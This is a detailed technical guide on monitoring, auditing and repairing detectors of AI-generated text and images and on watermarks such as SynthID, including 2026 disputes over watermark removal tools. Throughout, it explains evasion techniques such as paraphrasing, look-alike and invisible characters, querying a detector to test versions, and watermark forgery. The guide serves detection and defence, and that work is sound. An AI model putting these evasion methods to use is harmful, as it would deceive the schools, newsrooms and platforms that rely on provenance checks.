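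The sample has to include unflagged items. Operators often review only flagged items, since flags lead to decisions, but this would barely reveal the attack in the example above, where the share of flags that are correct falls from 97.5% to 96.3%. In a sample of 100 unflagged items, however, an auditor would expect to find about 4 AI-generated ones before the attack and about 15 after it.

Auditing a random sample of unflagged items works less well when AI content is rare. If only 1% of submissions are AI-generated, the same attack raises the AI share of unflagged items from 0.1% to 0.4%, and an audit of 100 items will usually find none with or without the attack. The operator can then audit more heavily where evasion seems likely, such as just below the threshold, and correct for this by giving items from heavily sampled groups less weight in the estimate. Every unflagged item still needs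 some chance of selection, or the audit will miss attacks that give AI content very low scores.

Auditors make mistakes too. If they recognise only half of the AI items, they will find only 7 or 8 of the 15 in the example. Rewritten text that evades a detector may also fool a reader, and some authors will have kept no drafts to check. The operator should report items of unresolved origin separately, because counting them all as human would hide the items the audit is meant to find.

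### Changes in the scores

Audits are slow and expensive, but a computer can compare every score with those from an earlier period. One common measure is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance. For each possible score, it takes the share of items at or below that score in each period, and then reports the largest difference:

*D* = max |*F*<sub>now</sub>(*s*) − *F*<sub>before</sub>(*s*)| over all scores *s*

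In the evasion example, the share of items at or below the threshold rises from 72.3% to 81.3%, so *D* is at least 0.09. With about 460 items from each period, a difference of that size is unlikely to be due to chance. A large platform scores so many items that even trivial differences are statistically significant, so it should base its alarm level on the normal variation between past weeks.

A drift statistic shows that scores have changed, but not why. Scores can change for reasons other than an attack, such as exam season at a school or the start of a war at a news site. The shape of the change can help identify the cause. If people use less AI, there are fewer high scores, but the remaining ones look as before. An attacker who revises an item until it passes will often stop soon after its score drops below the threshold, which leaves a cluster of scores just under the threshold. An attack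 prepared on another detector may not leave such a cluster, because the attacker never sees where the deployed detector's threshold lies.

The whole distribution of scores can also stay the same while errors grow. This can happen when evasion makes AI items score exactly like human ones and AI use grows at the same time, as in the last row of the table.

### When detectors disagree

Running a second detector is another inexpensive check. Suppose that two detectors each have a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 1% and make their errors independently. If 30% of items are AI-generated, 3.4% of all items are flagged by the second detector but not the first. If an attack lowers the first detector's TPR to 60% and doesn't affect the second, this share rises to 11.5%, and the operator has a list of items to investigate.

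Suppose that a third of the AI items evade both detectors. Each has a TPR of 60%, but the disagreement falls to 2.5% because both detectors miss the evasive items and so agree on them. The second detector should therefore rely on different evidence from the first. Two image detectors built on the same pretrained model are a poor pair because an attack on one often works on the other.

A watermark detector is better paired with a forensic detector, because removing a watermark can leave traces. *Removing the Watermark Is Not Enough* (2026) studied six methods of removing image watermarks and found that detectors could readily distinguish their output from clean images. It ran five of the methods on the same images and checked whether the watermark was gone, the picture still matched the original, and the detector for traces of removal failed to flag it. Only 1 of 750 outputs met all three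 conditions. According to the paper, this doesn't prove that undetectable removal is impossible, and such detector scores are a reason to look closer, never proof of malicious removal.

Most disagreements between a watermark detector and a forensic one, however, arise because the content never had a watermark. *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection* (2026) examined 200 images that people had made with OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 and shared on X. OpenAI's checker found a SynthID watermark in 36 of them (18%). None had signed metadata, because X removes it on upload. The low share of watermarked images was not a sign of widespread removal. The first marked images dated from 25 April 2026, while OpenAI was introducing the watermark, and most of the others never had one. An operator who compares the two kinds of detector therefore needs to know when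 each generator began marking its output.

### Query patterns and appeals

Typical signs that an attacker is testing versions of an item against the live detector are dozens of near-copies of one picture, small edits after each verdict, and a sudden stop once a version passes. Operators can find near-copies with a perceptual hash, a short fingerprint that changes little when the image changes little, and with similar methods for text. To do this, they must keep some record of what people submit, within whatever limits apply to storing it.

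Innocent users can behave the same way. A student who fears a false accusation may check an essay after every revision, and a newsroom may check many crops of one photograph. The pattern justifies adding the item to an audit, but it is weak evidence that the user is cheating. Some attackers leave no pattern because they spread their queries over many accounts, or test on a substitute detector and submit only the final version.

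Appeals help identify false positives. People whose work is wrongly flagged have a reason to complain, and they may provide drafts or original files that settle the matter. A cluster of successful appeals involving one group of writers or one camera model can reveal a problem that the average FPR does not show. It can also be the first sign that someone is adding forged watermarks to genuine photographs.

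People don't appeal when a detector misses their AI-generated content, so evasion produces no appeals, but it can distort the success rate of the appeals that do arrive. Of 10,000 items in the example, 7,000 are human-written, and the detector wrongly flags 70 of these. Suppose that half of the authors of those 70 items appeal and win, and that 10% of the people correctly flagged appeal and lose. Before the attack, 35 of 305 appeals succeed, or 11%. After it, the detector flags fewer AI items, so 35 of 215 succeed, or 16%. The operator might conclude that the detector is wrongly flagging more human authors, when its FPR is unchanged and it is missing more AI content. Changes in how many people know about the appeal process can mislead the operator in the same way.

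### Reports from outside

Journalists, researchers and users find failures that the operator's own tests miss, partly because they check content the operator would not have thought to test. In May 2026, NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, reported on real images that detectors had flagged as AI-generated. The chief executive of the detector company ZeroGPT replied that resizing, compression, unusual lighting, high contrast and blur can cause such errors, and that news images from conflict zones often have several of these qualities. If that is right, a detector may be least reliable on some of the photographs that people most need to check. An operator could add such photographs to the known samples.

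Outside reports often concern items whose origin nobody has established. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, found that Google's detector labelled five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI, although the politicians said they weren't. Google updated the detector after the investigation. The politicians' statements are evidence, but a staff member could have retouched a picture with an AI tool without telling them, in which case a watermark would be genuine. The original camera files would be stronger evidence.

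Three disputes from 2026, all about watermarks, show what an operator needs in order to check a report.

### Contradictory answers about one photograph

In January 2026, the White House posted a picture of the activist Nekima Levy Armstrong in tears during her arrest. The Homeland Security Secretary, Kristi Noem, had earlier posted the same scene with Levy Armstrong looking composed. Reporters from The Intercept (2026) asked Google's chatbot Gemini, which was then how the public accessed the SynthID detector for images, whether the tearful version came from Google's AI. The outlet published a story based on Gemini's answer that Google's tools had probably generated or modified the picture.

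The Intercept's *Google's AI Detection Tool Can't Decide* (2026) recounts that Google then said it could not reproduce the result. When the reporters tried again, Gemini's answer didn't mention SynthID, called the image an authentic photograph and described Levy Armstrong as stoic. In a third test, less than an hour later, the answer cited SynthID and said that the image was not made with Google AI. Google repeatedly asked for the exact wording of the original question. The reporters had not saved it, but they supplied the files and a description of the question so that Google could search its logs. Google never explained the discrepancy, and The Intercept revised its first story.

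The second of the three answers doesn't refer to SynthID, so it is evidence about the chatbot rather than the watermark detector. The other two contradict each other, so at least one must be wrong, but it isn't clear which. The White House did not dispute that the picture had been doctored, but whoever did it could have used another company's software, which would leave no Google watermark. The public had no separate SynthID checker at the time to settle the question.

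A similar problem six months later had a clearer outcome. *Warning* (Schenk, 2026) describes how the American fact-checking site Lead Stories noticed that Gemini gave conflicting answers about one video. The staff made a picture and a video with Gemini, took a photograph and a video of a real person, and uploaded them in four chats, varying whether the generated or the real file came first. In every chat, Gemini repeated its answer about the first file when asked about the second. Colleagues reproduced the fault with other files. The site published the files and the chats, and on 16 July Google said that it had fixed the problem everywhere. Lead Stories' tests appeared to confirm the fix.

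Nobody has shown that this fault caused the January answers. The outcomes differed because Lead Stories knew the origin of every file and had a procedure that others could repeat. It could therefore locate the fault in the chatbot without knowing how the detector worked. An operator who receives a report should save the original file, the exact question, the full answer, the time and the product used before trying to reproduce the result. The next step is to run the same procedure on a few files of known origin. If those also fail, the operator has a fault to trace. Otherwise, the reported item itself needs investigation.

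When a detector's interface explains its results, the explanations need checking too. Novak (2026), in *Google Launches New Website to Detect AI Fakes*, tested Gemini on an AI-generated picture of two American politicians with a McDonald's mascot. Gemini answered that someone had added the mascot to a real photograph of the politicians, but the whole picture was AI-generated. This answer would have counted as correct in a test that measured only whether the detector noticed AI.

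### The claim to have reverse-engineered SynthID

In April 2026, a software developer claimed to have worked out how SynthID marks images, and to be able to remove the watermark or insert it into other images. Weatherbed (2026) reported the claim for The Verge in *Has Google’s AI watermarking system been reverse-engineered?*. The article quotes a Google spokesperson, who said it was "incorrect to say this tool can systematically remove SynthID watermarks". Weatherbed had not tried the tool and didn't vouch for it.

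The developer and Google disagree less than the headline claim suggests. The developer admitted that they couldn't delete the watermark, and said the best result was to disrupt the decoder so that it failed to read the watermark. Google denied that the tool systematically removes watermarks, but this doesn't rule out that the tool sometimes prevents the detector from reading them. For someone who relies on the detector, an unreadable watermark is as bad as a missing one. The quoted denial also doesn't address insertion, which would be more serious because it could make genuine photographs look AI-generated.

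A fairly small test would settle most questions about a claimed method for removing or inserting a watermark. To test removal, the tester generates new images, confirms that the official detector finds the watermark in each, applies the method and checks them again. The tester also puts a second set of copies through ordinary compression of similar strength, because only losses beyond those caused by compression count as an effect of the method. If none of 30 images loses its watermark, the success rate is probably below 10%, which would refute a claim of reliable removal. Showing that the rate is probably below 1% would take about 300 images with no losses. To test insertion, the tester applies the method to photographs of known origin and counts how many the detector then identifies as watermarked.

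In April, few outsiders could have run this test properly, because Google's standalone checker was open only to journalists and other media professionals who had joined a waiting list. According to Novak, a public website replaced this arrangement on 7 October. The site recognises images and videos from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao, a Korean internet company. Outside claims about these watermarks are now much easier to check, so there is less reason to tolerate untested ones than there was in the spring.

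### Removal tools for Claude's watermark

The third dispute began with the text watermark that Anthropic introduced to comply with European law. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) reported the plan on 12 August, and developers released removal tools within days. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s AI watermark has already spawned tools to remove it*, which draws on reporting by Business Insider, describes one with more than 14,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub, whose developer built the first version in about five hours. Another developer said a tool had gained 8,500 users in a day, a figure Business Insider could not verify.

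Stars and user numbers show interest in a tool, but they don't show that it works. The most popular one came with no guarantee that the watermark was gone, and its developers could hardly have offered one. On 14 August, Anthropic was still saying that it would offer a detection service soon, so people outside the company had no official detector to test against. The same announcement said that "future Claude models" would carry the watermark. The Next Web dates the start of marking to 2 August, but if Anthropic's wording is accurate, some of the text that people first ran through these tools may have had no watermark to remove.

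The popular tool strips hidden characters and metadata, but this cannot affect the text watermark, which lies entirely in the choice of words. The tool also rewrites the text, which may well remove the watermark. CREATe, a copyright research centre at the University of Glasgow, points out that people have long made software for stripping metadata and watermarks.

The reports are good evidence that many people want to remove the mark, which gives an operator reason to test rewritten text sooner, even without accepting the developers' claims. They give no estimate of how far the TPR has fallen. By December 2026, some organisations could measure this, because Anthropic had opened its detector in a private preview to regulators, fact-checkers, independent researchers and several other groups. A useful test would start with long passages from models known to apply the watermark, and keep those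 in which the detector finds it. The tester would then compare how often the mark is lost when the tool processes these passages and when an ordinary AI model rewrites them. If the rates are equal, the tool has made a known weakness easier to exploit but has not created a new one.

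## Repairing a detector after a successful attack

Monitoring can show that a detector has started to miss AI content or to flag human work, but the operator has to know why before choosing a remedy. For example, lowering the threshold helps if all scores have dropped by the same amount, but it adds false accusations if an attack has made AI text score like human text. Limiting queries can slow further attacks while the operator looks for the cause.

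### Reproducing the failure

The operator begins with items of known origin and makes an altered copy of each, then scores both with the detector version and threshold in use when the failure occurred. If the detector catches 95 of 100 original AI texts but only 40 of the altered copies, the alteration is the cause. If it also catches only 42 of the originals, the problem is more likely a new generator.

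*MGTEVAL* (2026) describes a test platform that stores each altered text with a record of which original it came from and the type of attack, so an operator can test the repaired detector on the same pairs of original and altered texts. The platform alters only AI text, so the operator has to prepare altered human texts separately. The operator should set some pairs aside until the repair is finished, because a repair will nearly always work on the examples used to develop it.

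### Finding the signal that failed

One way to find what caused the error is to undo one kind of change at a time and score the item again. If removing invisible characters restores the score, those characters caused the error. If it doesn't, the attack has probably changed the wording.

Comparing AUROC with the error rates at the live threshold can also show whether the threshold is the problem. If AUROC is still high but the error rates have risen, the detector still ranks AI items above human ones, and only the threshold is in the wrong place. Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, found this pattern in an image detector retrained for one new generator after another. Its accuracy on images from an earlier generator, Imagen 3, fell while its AUROC stayed high, and refitting the final decision step recovered most of the lost accuracy.

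| What the tests show | Likely cause | Remedy to try first |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaning the characters restores the scores | Altered characters produce unfamiliar tokens | Clean every input before scoring |
| AUROC is still high, but errors at the live threshold have risen | Human and AI scores have moved together | Reset the threshold |
| AUROC has fallen on altered items only | The attack has changed features the detector relies on | Train on altered items, or add a different detector |
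| AUROC has fallen on unaltered items from one generator | The training data contain too little from that generator | Add its output to the training data |
| A watermark has become easy to remove or forge | The decoder is weak, or attackers have learned the pattern | Update the decoder, or change the key or version |

### Cleaning the input

Cleaning the text takes the least work of any remedy because it requires no retraining. Shill and Nandi removed invisible characters, used a table of 47 pairs to turn look-alike characters back into ordinary letters, and converted the text to a standard form. This exactly restored 97% of the texts with invisible characters. On texts with look-alike letters, the nine detectors regained between 86% and 104% of their normal detection rate with their thresholds unchanged.

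Cleaning can also damage unaltered text. A larger table, with 1,861 substitutions, removed 98% of the look-alike characters, while the small one removed 62%. But the larger table changed 15% of unaltered documents, compared with 3% for the small one, and four of the nine detectors then flagged more human texts. A table that covers the attacks seen so far is therefore better than the most complete one available.

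Cleaning cannot restore words that an attacker has replaced. Shill and Nandi tested a more drastic defense, scoring five paraphrases of each document instead of the original so that the attacker no longer controlled the final wording. Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC fell from 0.95 to 0.81 on unaltered text and from 0.96 to 0.77 on text that an attack had already paraphrased, because the defense's paraphrasing overwrote the evidence of authorship.

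### Training on the attack

Adversarial training adds altered AI items to the training data, labelled as AI. Duan, Zhou and Li (2026), in *Fight Poison with Poison*, use a training objective that shows the main trade-off. For an original text *x* with true label *y* and a rewritten version *x*′, part of the quantity to minimise is

*L* = −log *P*(*y* | *x*) − α log *P*(AI | *x*′)

The first term penalises errors on original texts and the second penalises missed rewrites. A larger α puts more weight on the attack but risks more errors on ordinary text. Duan and colleagues report that this risk is greatest when training examples are scarce. With so few examples, earlier adversarially trained detectors also fell close to chance under a stronger rewriting attack. Their own method held the average success rate of four attacks to about 10%, 3.7 percentage points better than earlier methods.

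Their method also has an AI model rewrite the human training texts and labels the results as AI. This teaches the detector to flag human drafts that AI has edited, so an operator who permits such editing should leave those examples out.

### Where DeBERTa-ConPara's robustness came from

In October 2026, Mady, Li and colleagues presented a text detector that combines cleaning with adversarial training (*DeBERTa-ConPara*). They trained it on 1.55 million texts, mostly from four public collections. One was RAID, whose organisers keep the labels of its test set secret. On that test set, the detector had a TPR of 99.01% at 5% FPR and 96.57% at 1% FPR. On two other collections, HC3 Plus and MAGE, its balanced accuracy averaged 93.14% at one fixed threshold. Balanced accuracy is the average of the TPR and the share of human texts that the detector leaves unflagged.

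The RAID result measures performance on known attacks, because the hidden test uses the same generators and eleven attacks as the part of RAID available for training. HC3 Plus and MAGE also supplied training data, but not the test texts. The 93.14% is the average of 99.69%, 96.23% and 83.50%. The lowest score is for AI summaries, translations and paraphrases of existing text, which are probably closer to evasion by rewriting than the texts behind the other two scores.

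To find out where the robustness came from, Mady and colleagues separately varied whether they cleaned the training texts and whether they cleaned each text before scoring it. The table gives the TPR at 1% FPR on the hidden test.

| | Scored without cleaning | Scored after cleaning |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on cleaned text | 79.5% | 94.5% |
| Trained on raw text | 93.8% | 96.6% |

Cleaning the training texts hurt the detector because it turned many attacked texts back into copies of their originals, which the software then discarded. This left the detector without examples of those attacks. Almost all of the difference between the four versions came from two attacks, look-alike letters and invisible characters. Neither choice had much effect on the other nine.

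Without either defence, the detector caught 11% of AI texts with look-alike letters. Training on raw text raised this to 86%, and cleaning before scoring raised it to 97%. For invisible characters, the figures were 1%, 74% and 97%. Mady and colleagues conclude that training on attacked text accounted for most of the improvement, but that depends on which defence is added first. Cleaning restores these texts to nearly their original form, so with cleaning alone the detector should catch about 95% of them, the rate for unaltered text in the version trained on cleaned text. An operator facing only these two attacks could therefore probably skip the retraining.

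The smaller differences in the table may be due to chance. When Mady and colleagues trained one configuration three times from different random starting points, the TPR at 1% FPR varied by 10.7 percentage points.

They also tried about six times as much RAID training data, which gave the detector more examples of the same attacks. This raised its TPR at 1% FPR by 0.55 percentage points on RAID's hidden test but lowered it by 3.42 points on MAGE texts that neither version had seen in training.

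### Text outside the training data

In *UTS at ELOQUENT 2026 Voight-Kampff*, Galat and Rizoiu (2026) examined which weaknesses remain in a detector after adversarial training. ELOQUENT runs a competition in which participants try to generate text that detectors mistake for human writing. Galat and Rizoiu used four language models to reproduce the attack that won in 2025. A detector trained without examples of the attack missed between 57% and 99% of the resulting texts, depending on which language model wrote them. A detector retrained on such examples missed at most 2.5%.

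The retraining reversed the attack's effect, making attacked text easier to detect than ordinary AI text. But if the reported figures are plain differences in miss rates, the retrained detector missed roughly half to three quarters of the ordinary AI texts, which is a larger gap than the one the retraining closed.

Galat and Rizoiu then generated kinds of text that the detector's training data hardly covered. One kind evaded a retrained detector at a rate of 0.798, and another evaded a differently retrained detector at a rate of 0.65. To lower the first rate, they added about 1,000 human passages of similar writing to the training data, but the rate rose to 0.846. The training data included no AI examples of this kind, so the added passages probably trained the detector to classify such writing as human. The experiment doesn't show whether a balanced set of human and AI examples would also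 fail.

The evasion rates come from one language model and 20 topics in English, so they don't reliably show how often such text would evade detection elsewhere. They are still good evidence that a detector's success against a known attack is a weak predictor of its success against the next one. DeBERTa-ConPara's high score on known attacks is consistent with this.

### Adding new generators

When a detector fails on a new generator, the direct remedy is to train it on that generator's output, but it may then get worse at recognising older generators. Cai and colleagues measured this by fine-tuning five ordinary image detectors on eight generators in sequence, each time using only the newest generator. At the end, accuracy on the earlier generators had fallen by an average of 1.2 to 30.3 percentage points from its best level, depending on the detector. The worst, NPR, averaged 95% accuracy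 on each generator just after training on it, but only 69% across all eight at the end.

Keeping some old samples reduces this loss. Cai and colleagues stored 50 real and 50 generated images for each generator and used them to refit the final decision step after every update. After four generators, this refitting alone raised a simple method's average accuracy from 69% to 96%, so a misplaced decision boundary had caused much of the apparent forgetting. The full method, which also changes how the detector learns new features, reached 99.4% after all eight generators.

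Eight hundred images take up little storage, but an operator may not be allowed to keep users' content for this purpose and in that case would need samples from other sources. *EvoKnow* (2026) describes an alternative that keeps no old generated images. It freezes the shared part of the detector and adds a separate component for new evidence. The detector grows with each addition and has to select the right component for each image.

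### Combining detectors

A second detector helps if it catches what the first one misses. In the UTS study, the retrained detector and three detectors trained only on standard competition data mostly failed on different texts. The kinds of writing that evaded the retrained detector 66% to 85% of the time evaded the other three at most 19% of the time on average. Other kinds evaded those three 69% to 93% of the time, but evaded the retrained detector at most 9% of the time. One exception was the attack with the evasion rate of 0.65, which also evaded each of the other three at least 97% of the time.

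Combining detectors also changes how many human texts are falsely flagged. If the operator flags a text when either detector does, the combined FPR can be as high as the sum of the two, so two detectors with an FPR of 1% each could together flag 2% of human texts. Keeping the total at 1% may require stricter thresholds, which lower each detector's TPR. Requiring both detectors to agree reduces false flags, but an attacker then has to evade only one of them.

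### Moving the threshold

Lowering the threshold is a tempting repair because it restores the TPR immediately. The following example uses the earlier set of 10,000 documents, 1,000 of them AI-generated, and assumes that human and AI scores follow bell curves of equal width. The threshold is measured in standard deviations above the average human score. The attack lowers only the AI scores.

| | Threshold | TPR | FPR | AI documents flagged | Human documents flagged | Share of flags that are right |
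|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 2.33 | 90% | 1% | 900 | 90 | 91% |
| After the attack | 2.33 | 30% | 1% | 300 | 90 | 77% |
| Lower threshold | 1.64 | 56% | 5% | 562 | 450 | 56% |
| Original TPR restored | 0.52 | 90% | 30% | 900 | about 2,700 | 25% |

In the last row, the detector catches as many AI documents as before the attack, but about 2,700 people are falsely accused instead of 90. The attack has moved the scores of AI documents into a range that includes many human documents, and no threshold can separate documents with the same score.

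The detector could return "uncertain" for scores between 0.52 and 2.33, so that the operator doesn't have to choose between these errors. It would then give no verdict on about 3,200 of the 10,000 documents, and someone would have to review them by other means. Gowal and colleagues recommend that watermark detectors have a similar option to abstain. They set the limits from a collection of watermarked and unwatermarked examples, which the operator can update without retraining the model.

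The trade-off in moving a threshold depends on the detector and the kind of text. One comparison model that Mady and colleagues trained caught 35% of AI texts about books at 1% FPR and 99% at 5% FPR. An operator who can tolerate a 5% FPR might accept that trade-off, but a school that acts on every flag should not.

### Changing watermark keys and versions

A watermark's decoder is easier to replace than its encoder. Gowal and colleagues explain that an improved decoder can help with images already in circulation, whereas a new encoder protects only images made from then on. If attackers exploit a weakness in the decoder, updating it may solve the problem for both old and new images, but old images remain vulnerable if the marks themselves are too similar to one another.

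The provider still has to read the old watermarks, and the law may require it. Supporting several versions takes more computing, complicates the final decision and can carry old weaknesses into the new system. For example, a forger could imitate an old version that the detector still accepts. Gowal and colleagues suggest storing a fingerprint of each generated image and accepting a watermark only if the image also matches a stored fingerprint. This makes forgery harder, but storage is costly and false matches increase as the collection grows.

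Changing the key has a statistical cost as well. If the detector tests *r* keys independently, each with a false positive rate of α, the chance that unmarked content matches at least one is

FPR = 1 − (1 − α)<sup>*r*</sup>

With ten keys and an α of 1%, the overall FPR is 9.6%. Bringing it back to 1% requires an α of about 0.1% for each key, which raises the threshold on *z* from 2.33 to 3.09. For the 400-token green-list passages described earlier, the detection rate falls from 95% to about 83% if they are unedited, and from 36% to about 14% if they have lost half their signal. For a related method, *Multi-use LLM Watermarking and the False Detection Problem* (2025) derives a limit on false positives that also rises with the number of keys and falls with the length of the text.

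Using several keys can also defend against forgery. *Mitigating Watermark Forgery in Generative Models via Randomized Key Selection* (Aremu, Hussein and colleagues, 2025) describes a scheme in which the generator picks a key at random for each response, and the detector accepts a text as genuine only if exactly one key matches. A forger who learns from many responses tends to reproduce traces of several keys at once, which reveals the forgery. With four keys, the success rate for forging harmful text fell from as much as 87% to as little as 1%. These tests assume that the forger can't sort the responses by key and has no access to the detector, so a public detector would need separate tests.

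If a new key isn't enough, the provider can change the watermark's design, but must still trade resistance to editing against resistance to forgery. *Know the Design, Pick the Attack* (2026) found that text watermarks whose key depends on the previous few tokens are almost never forged but lose most of their signal to paraphrasing, while those with a stable key survive paraphrasing better but are easier to forge. The right choice depends on whether removal or forgery would do more harm.

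### Testing for regressions

A regression is something that worked before the repair and no longer does. To find regressions, the operator runs the old and new versions on the same known samples and examines the items they classify differently. Suppose that, among 1,000 AI items, the new version detects 60 that the old one missed but misses 25 that the old one detected. The TPR rises by 3.5 percentage points, but if all 25 come from one generator, the repair may have made the detector useless for that generator.

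The operator should repeat the whole release test on the new version and break the results down by subject. Mady and colleagues added 30 hand-made measures of style to their detector. In one configuration, this lowered the overall TPR at 1% FPR by 7 percentage points, but the TPR on poetry fell from 88% to 38%.

Developers also need a final test that they haven't used to choose between repairs, because relying only on validation texts can lead them to release the worse detector. Mady and colleagues compared a detector built on the language model RoBERTa with one built on BERT. The RoBERTa detector's TPR was nine points higher on their own validation texts but 19 points lower on RAID's hidden test.

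### Releasing the repair

The released system has to prepare its input the way the developers tested. In the DeBERTa-ConPara experiment, the detector trained on cleaned text lost 15 percentage points of TPR when the software didn't clean the input. Leaving out one processing step during installation could therefore undo a successful repair. Running known samples through the live upload page after installation would reveal the mistake.

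Before relying on the new version, the operator can run it alongside the old one without acting on its verdicts. A sudden rise in flags for one language or file type would justify a closer look. The operator should keep the old version available in case the new one fails, and should store the detector version and threshold with every verdict.

### Past results

Without that information, the operator can't tell which past verdicts the fault affected. If the fault caused false flags, the operator should review the affected cases and contact the people involved. Wallace (2026), in *Senior at UH Downtown prevails after being accused of handing in assignments*, reports that a student at the University of Houston-Downtown successfully appealed an "F" given over alleged AI use. An operator who knows of a fault should not wait for each person to appeal, because some will not know that they can.

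Reopening unflagged cases to find AI content the detector missed is harder to justify. In the threshold example, the attack leaves 700 AI documents and 8,910 human ones unflagged. If a repaired detector catches 80% of those AI documents and wrongly flags 1% of the human ones, it produces 560 correct new flags and 89 false ones. The falsely flagged authors had already passed the check, and some will have deleted the drafts that could clear them.

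Rescoring old work after every update adds to this risk. Five versions that each have an FPR of 1% and make independent errors would together falsely flag almost 5% of human authors. Real versions share many errors, so the true figure would be lower, though still above 1%. The operator can use the new results to correct published estimates of AI use without accusing anyone, and can reopen individual cases only when the stakes are high and there is other evidence.

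## Who may query a detector and what the answers reveal

A repair lasts longer if attackers need more time to find the repaired detector's weaknesses. That time depends partly on who may submit content to the detector, how often, and how much each reply reveals.

### Why replies help attackers

An honest user submits a picture to find out where it came from, but an attacker who generated the picture already knows its origin and uses the reply to learn whether this version would evade detection. The operator can't easily answer only the honest user, because both submit the same kind of file.

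Attackers can make an unreliable attack more dependable by querying a detector, even if it answers only yes or no. Suppose an alteration hides a watermark half the time. An attacker who can't query the detector has to publish an altered picture without knowing whether it will pass. If the attacker can check five versions first, and each has an independent chance of passing, there is a 97% chance (1 − 0.5⁵) that at least one will pass. The real advantage is smaller, because versions of the same picture tend to pass or fail together.

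A numerical score reveals more than a verdict. Information theory measures the difference in bits. If a detector answers "yes" with probability *p*, its reply carries on average

*H* = −*p* log<sub>2</sub> *p* − (1 − *p*) log<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*) bits

A detector's yes-or-no verdict carries one bit of information when both answers are equally likely. But when an item scores far above the threshold, small changes almost never alter the verdict, and if the chance of another "yes" is 99%, the verdict carries only 0.08 bits. If the detector returns a score, the score usually moves a little with every change, so an attacker can see whether a change helped long before the verdict flips.

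| Form of reply | Possible replies | Most information per reply |
|---|---|---|
| Detected or not detected | 2 | 1 bit |
| One of three labels | 3 | 1.6 bits |
| A score from 0 to 100 in whole points | 101 | 6.7 bits |
| Detected or not, for each of ten segments | 1,024 | 10 bits |

Real detectors seldom reach these upper limits because some replies are much more common than others. Replacing a score with a few categories gives attackers less information, but it also prevents honest users from telling a borderline result from a clear one.

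Some detectors report where in a file they found a watermark. In an example from Google, the Gemini app finds the SynthID watermark in a video's audio between 10 and 20 seconds but not in its visuals. A journalist could use this result to learn that someone had added a synthetic voice to genuine footage, and an attacker could use it to learn which part of a file still carried the watermark.

A public checker for signed metadata reveals nothing that an attacker couldn't find out alone, because anyone can verify a signature with the public key. Anthropic offers the public a free checker for the signed metadata in Claude's files but restricts access to its text watermark detector.

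### Access in late 2026

OpenAI has a public web tool that accepts one image, audio file or PDF at a time and reports whether it finds signed metadata, a SynthID watermark or neither. Since July 2026, organisations have also been able to check images and audio through an API. The API reports each signal as "detected" or "not detected", sometimes with the model and the time of generation, but gives no score, according to OpenAI's guide, *Content provenance*. Strict rate limits guard against misuse, though organisations can apply for higher ones. The guide also forbids using repeated queries to reverse-engineer, remove or evade a watermark. This rule gives OpenAI grounds to close an attacker's account, but it won't stop someone who is determined to break it.

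Access to OpenAI's text detector is much narrower. Organisations have to apply, and OpenAI decides case by case. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users*, reports that the company gave the risk of false positives and missed watermarks as one reason for limiting access. Anthropic's private preview for text is similarly restricted, though it is also open to selected companies that need to check their own Claude output to meet legal obligations. Anthropic plans to widen access over time.

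Google has moved from restricted to open access. In May 2025, it announced its checking website in *SynthID Detector*, offering the site to early testers and putting journalists, media professionals and researchers on a waiting list. Google's *SynthID Detector onboarding form* required applicants to be active journalists or verification professionals with a corporate email address, and gave security as the reason for one of its conditions. Kohli and Richardson (2025), in *How we're bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app*, announced that anyone could check images by asking Gemini. Google says people had used Gemini's checks 50 million times by May 2026.

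The website opened to the public on 7 October 2026. Users still need a Google, Apple or OpenAI account, and Google confirmed there was no other way to get access, Simons (2026) reports in *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all*. This requirement lets Google count requests per account, but it excludes people who have none of the three. In May 2026, organisations had to register for early access to Google's separate programming interface (InfoQ, 2026).

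The 2025 website also accepted text, but Google DeepMind's current product page, *Google SynthID*, lists only images, video and audio. So none of the three companies appears to offer the public an official way to check text for watermarks.

Opening the detector website to the public probably changed the risk of attack less than it seems, because anyone could already check for the watermark through Gemini. But Gemini combines the watermark check with its own reasoning, and its answers have sometimes contradicted each other. A dedicated detector should give more consistent results, which helps attackers as well as honest users.

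Sharing a watermark also weakens each company's rate limits. Simons explains that OpenAI's tool recognises only OpenAI's SynthID marks, while Google's website recognises those of several companies. Someone who has reached OpenAI's limit could keep checking the same image on Google's site. Companies that share a watermark would have to coordinate their limits to restrict queries effectively.

### The case for open access

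A watermark is useful only to people who can detect it. Byrne (2026), in *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise*, quotes Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist and former OpenAI researcher, who was "gratified" that the European Union had passed its law but "disappointed" that the public had no effective detection tools. If detection requires special access, a hoax can reach millions of people before a journalist with that access has checked it.

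Public access to image detectors seems worth the risk that hoaxers will check their own pictures, because many fakes circulate with their watermarks intact. The watermark in the hoax picture of Mitch McConnell, for example, survived screenshots and repeated sharing. A public detector catches fakes like this one, even if a careful attacker can use it to prepare one that is harder to detect.

Independent audits are another reason for open access. When a developer claimed in April to have reverse-engineered SynthID, few outsiders could test the claim. Auditors need higher query limits than the public, however. Confirming a false positive rate (FPR) below 0.1% requires testing 3,000 human-made items, which would take two months at 50 queries a day. The same limit might barely slow an attacker who wants to disguise a single picture. If the company alone decides who gets higher limits, it can deny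 them to its critics.

If a university can query a text detector but its students can't, a student accused on the basis of the detector's result can't confirm what it found or that the university submitted the right essay. But students with unrestricted access could test rewritten essays before handing them in. An independent reviewer could instead rerun the detector on only the disputed text, which takes one query and reveals very little that would help a student cheat. A rerun may repeat the same mistake, though, so the student would still need drafts or other evidence.

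### The case for restricted access

Restricting queries slows adaptive attacks, but how much this helps depends on what else attackers can do. Attackers of forensic detectors can often work against a substitute detector instead of querying the target. In tests by Mavali and colleagues, images altered to fool several substitutes did far more damage than images altered using a limited number of queries to the target. Rate limits would not have prevented the more damaging attack.

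A watermark detector is harder to imitate because it depends on secret information, but someone can still remove a text watermark by paraphrasing, without access to the detector. Restricting who may query the detector probably does more against forgery, since a forger usually wants to check that the official detector accepts the forged mark before relying on it.

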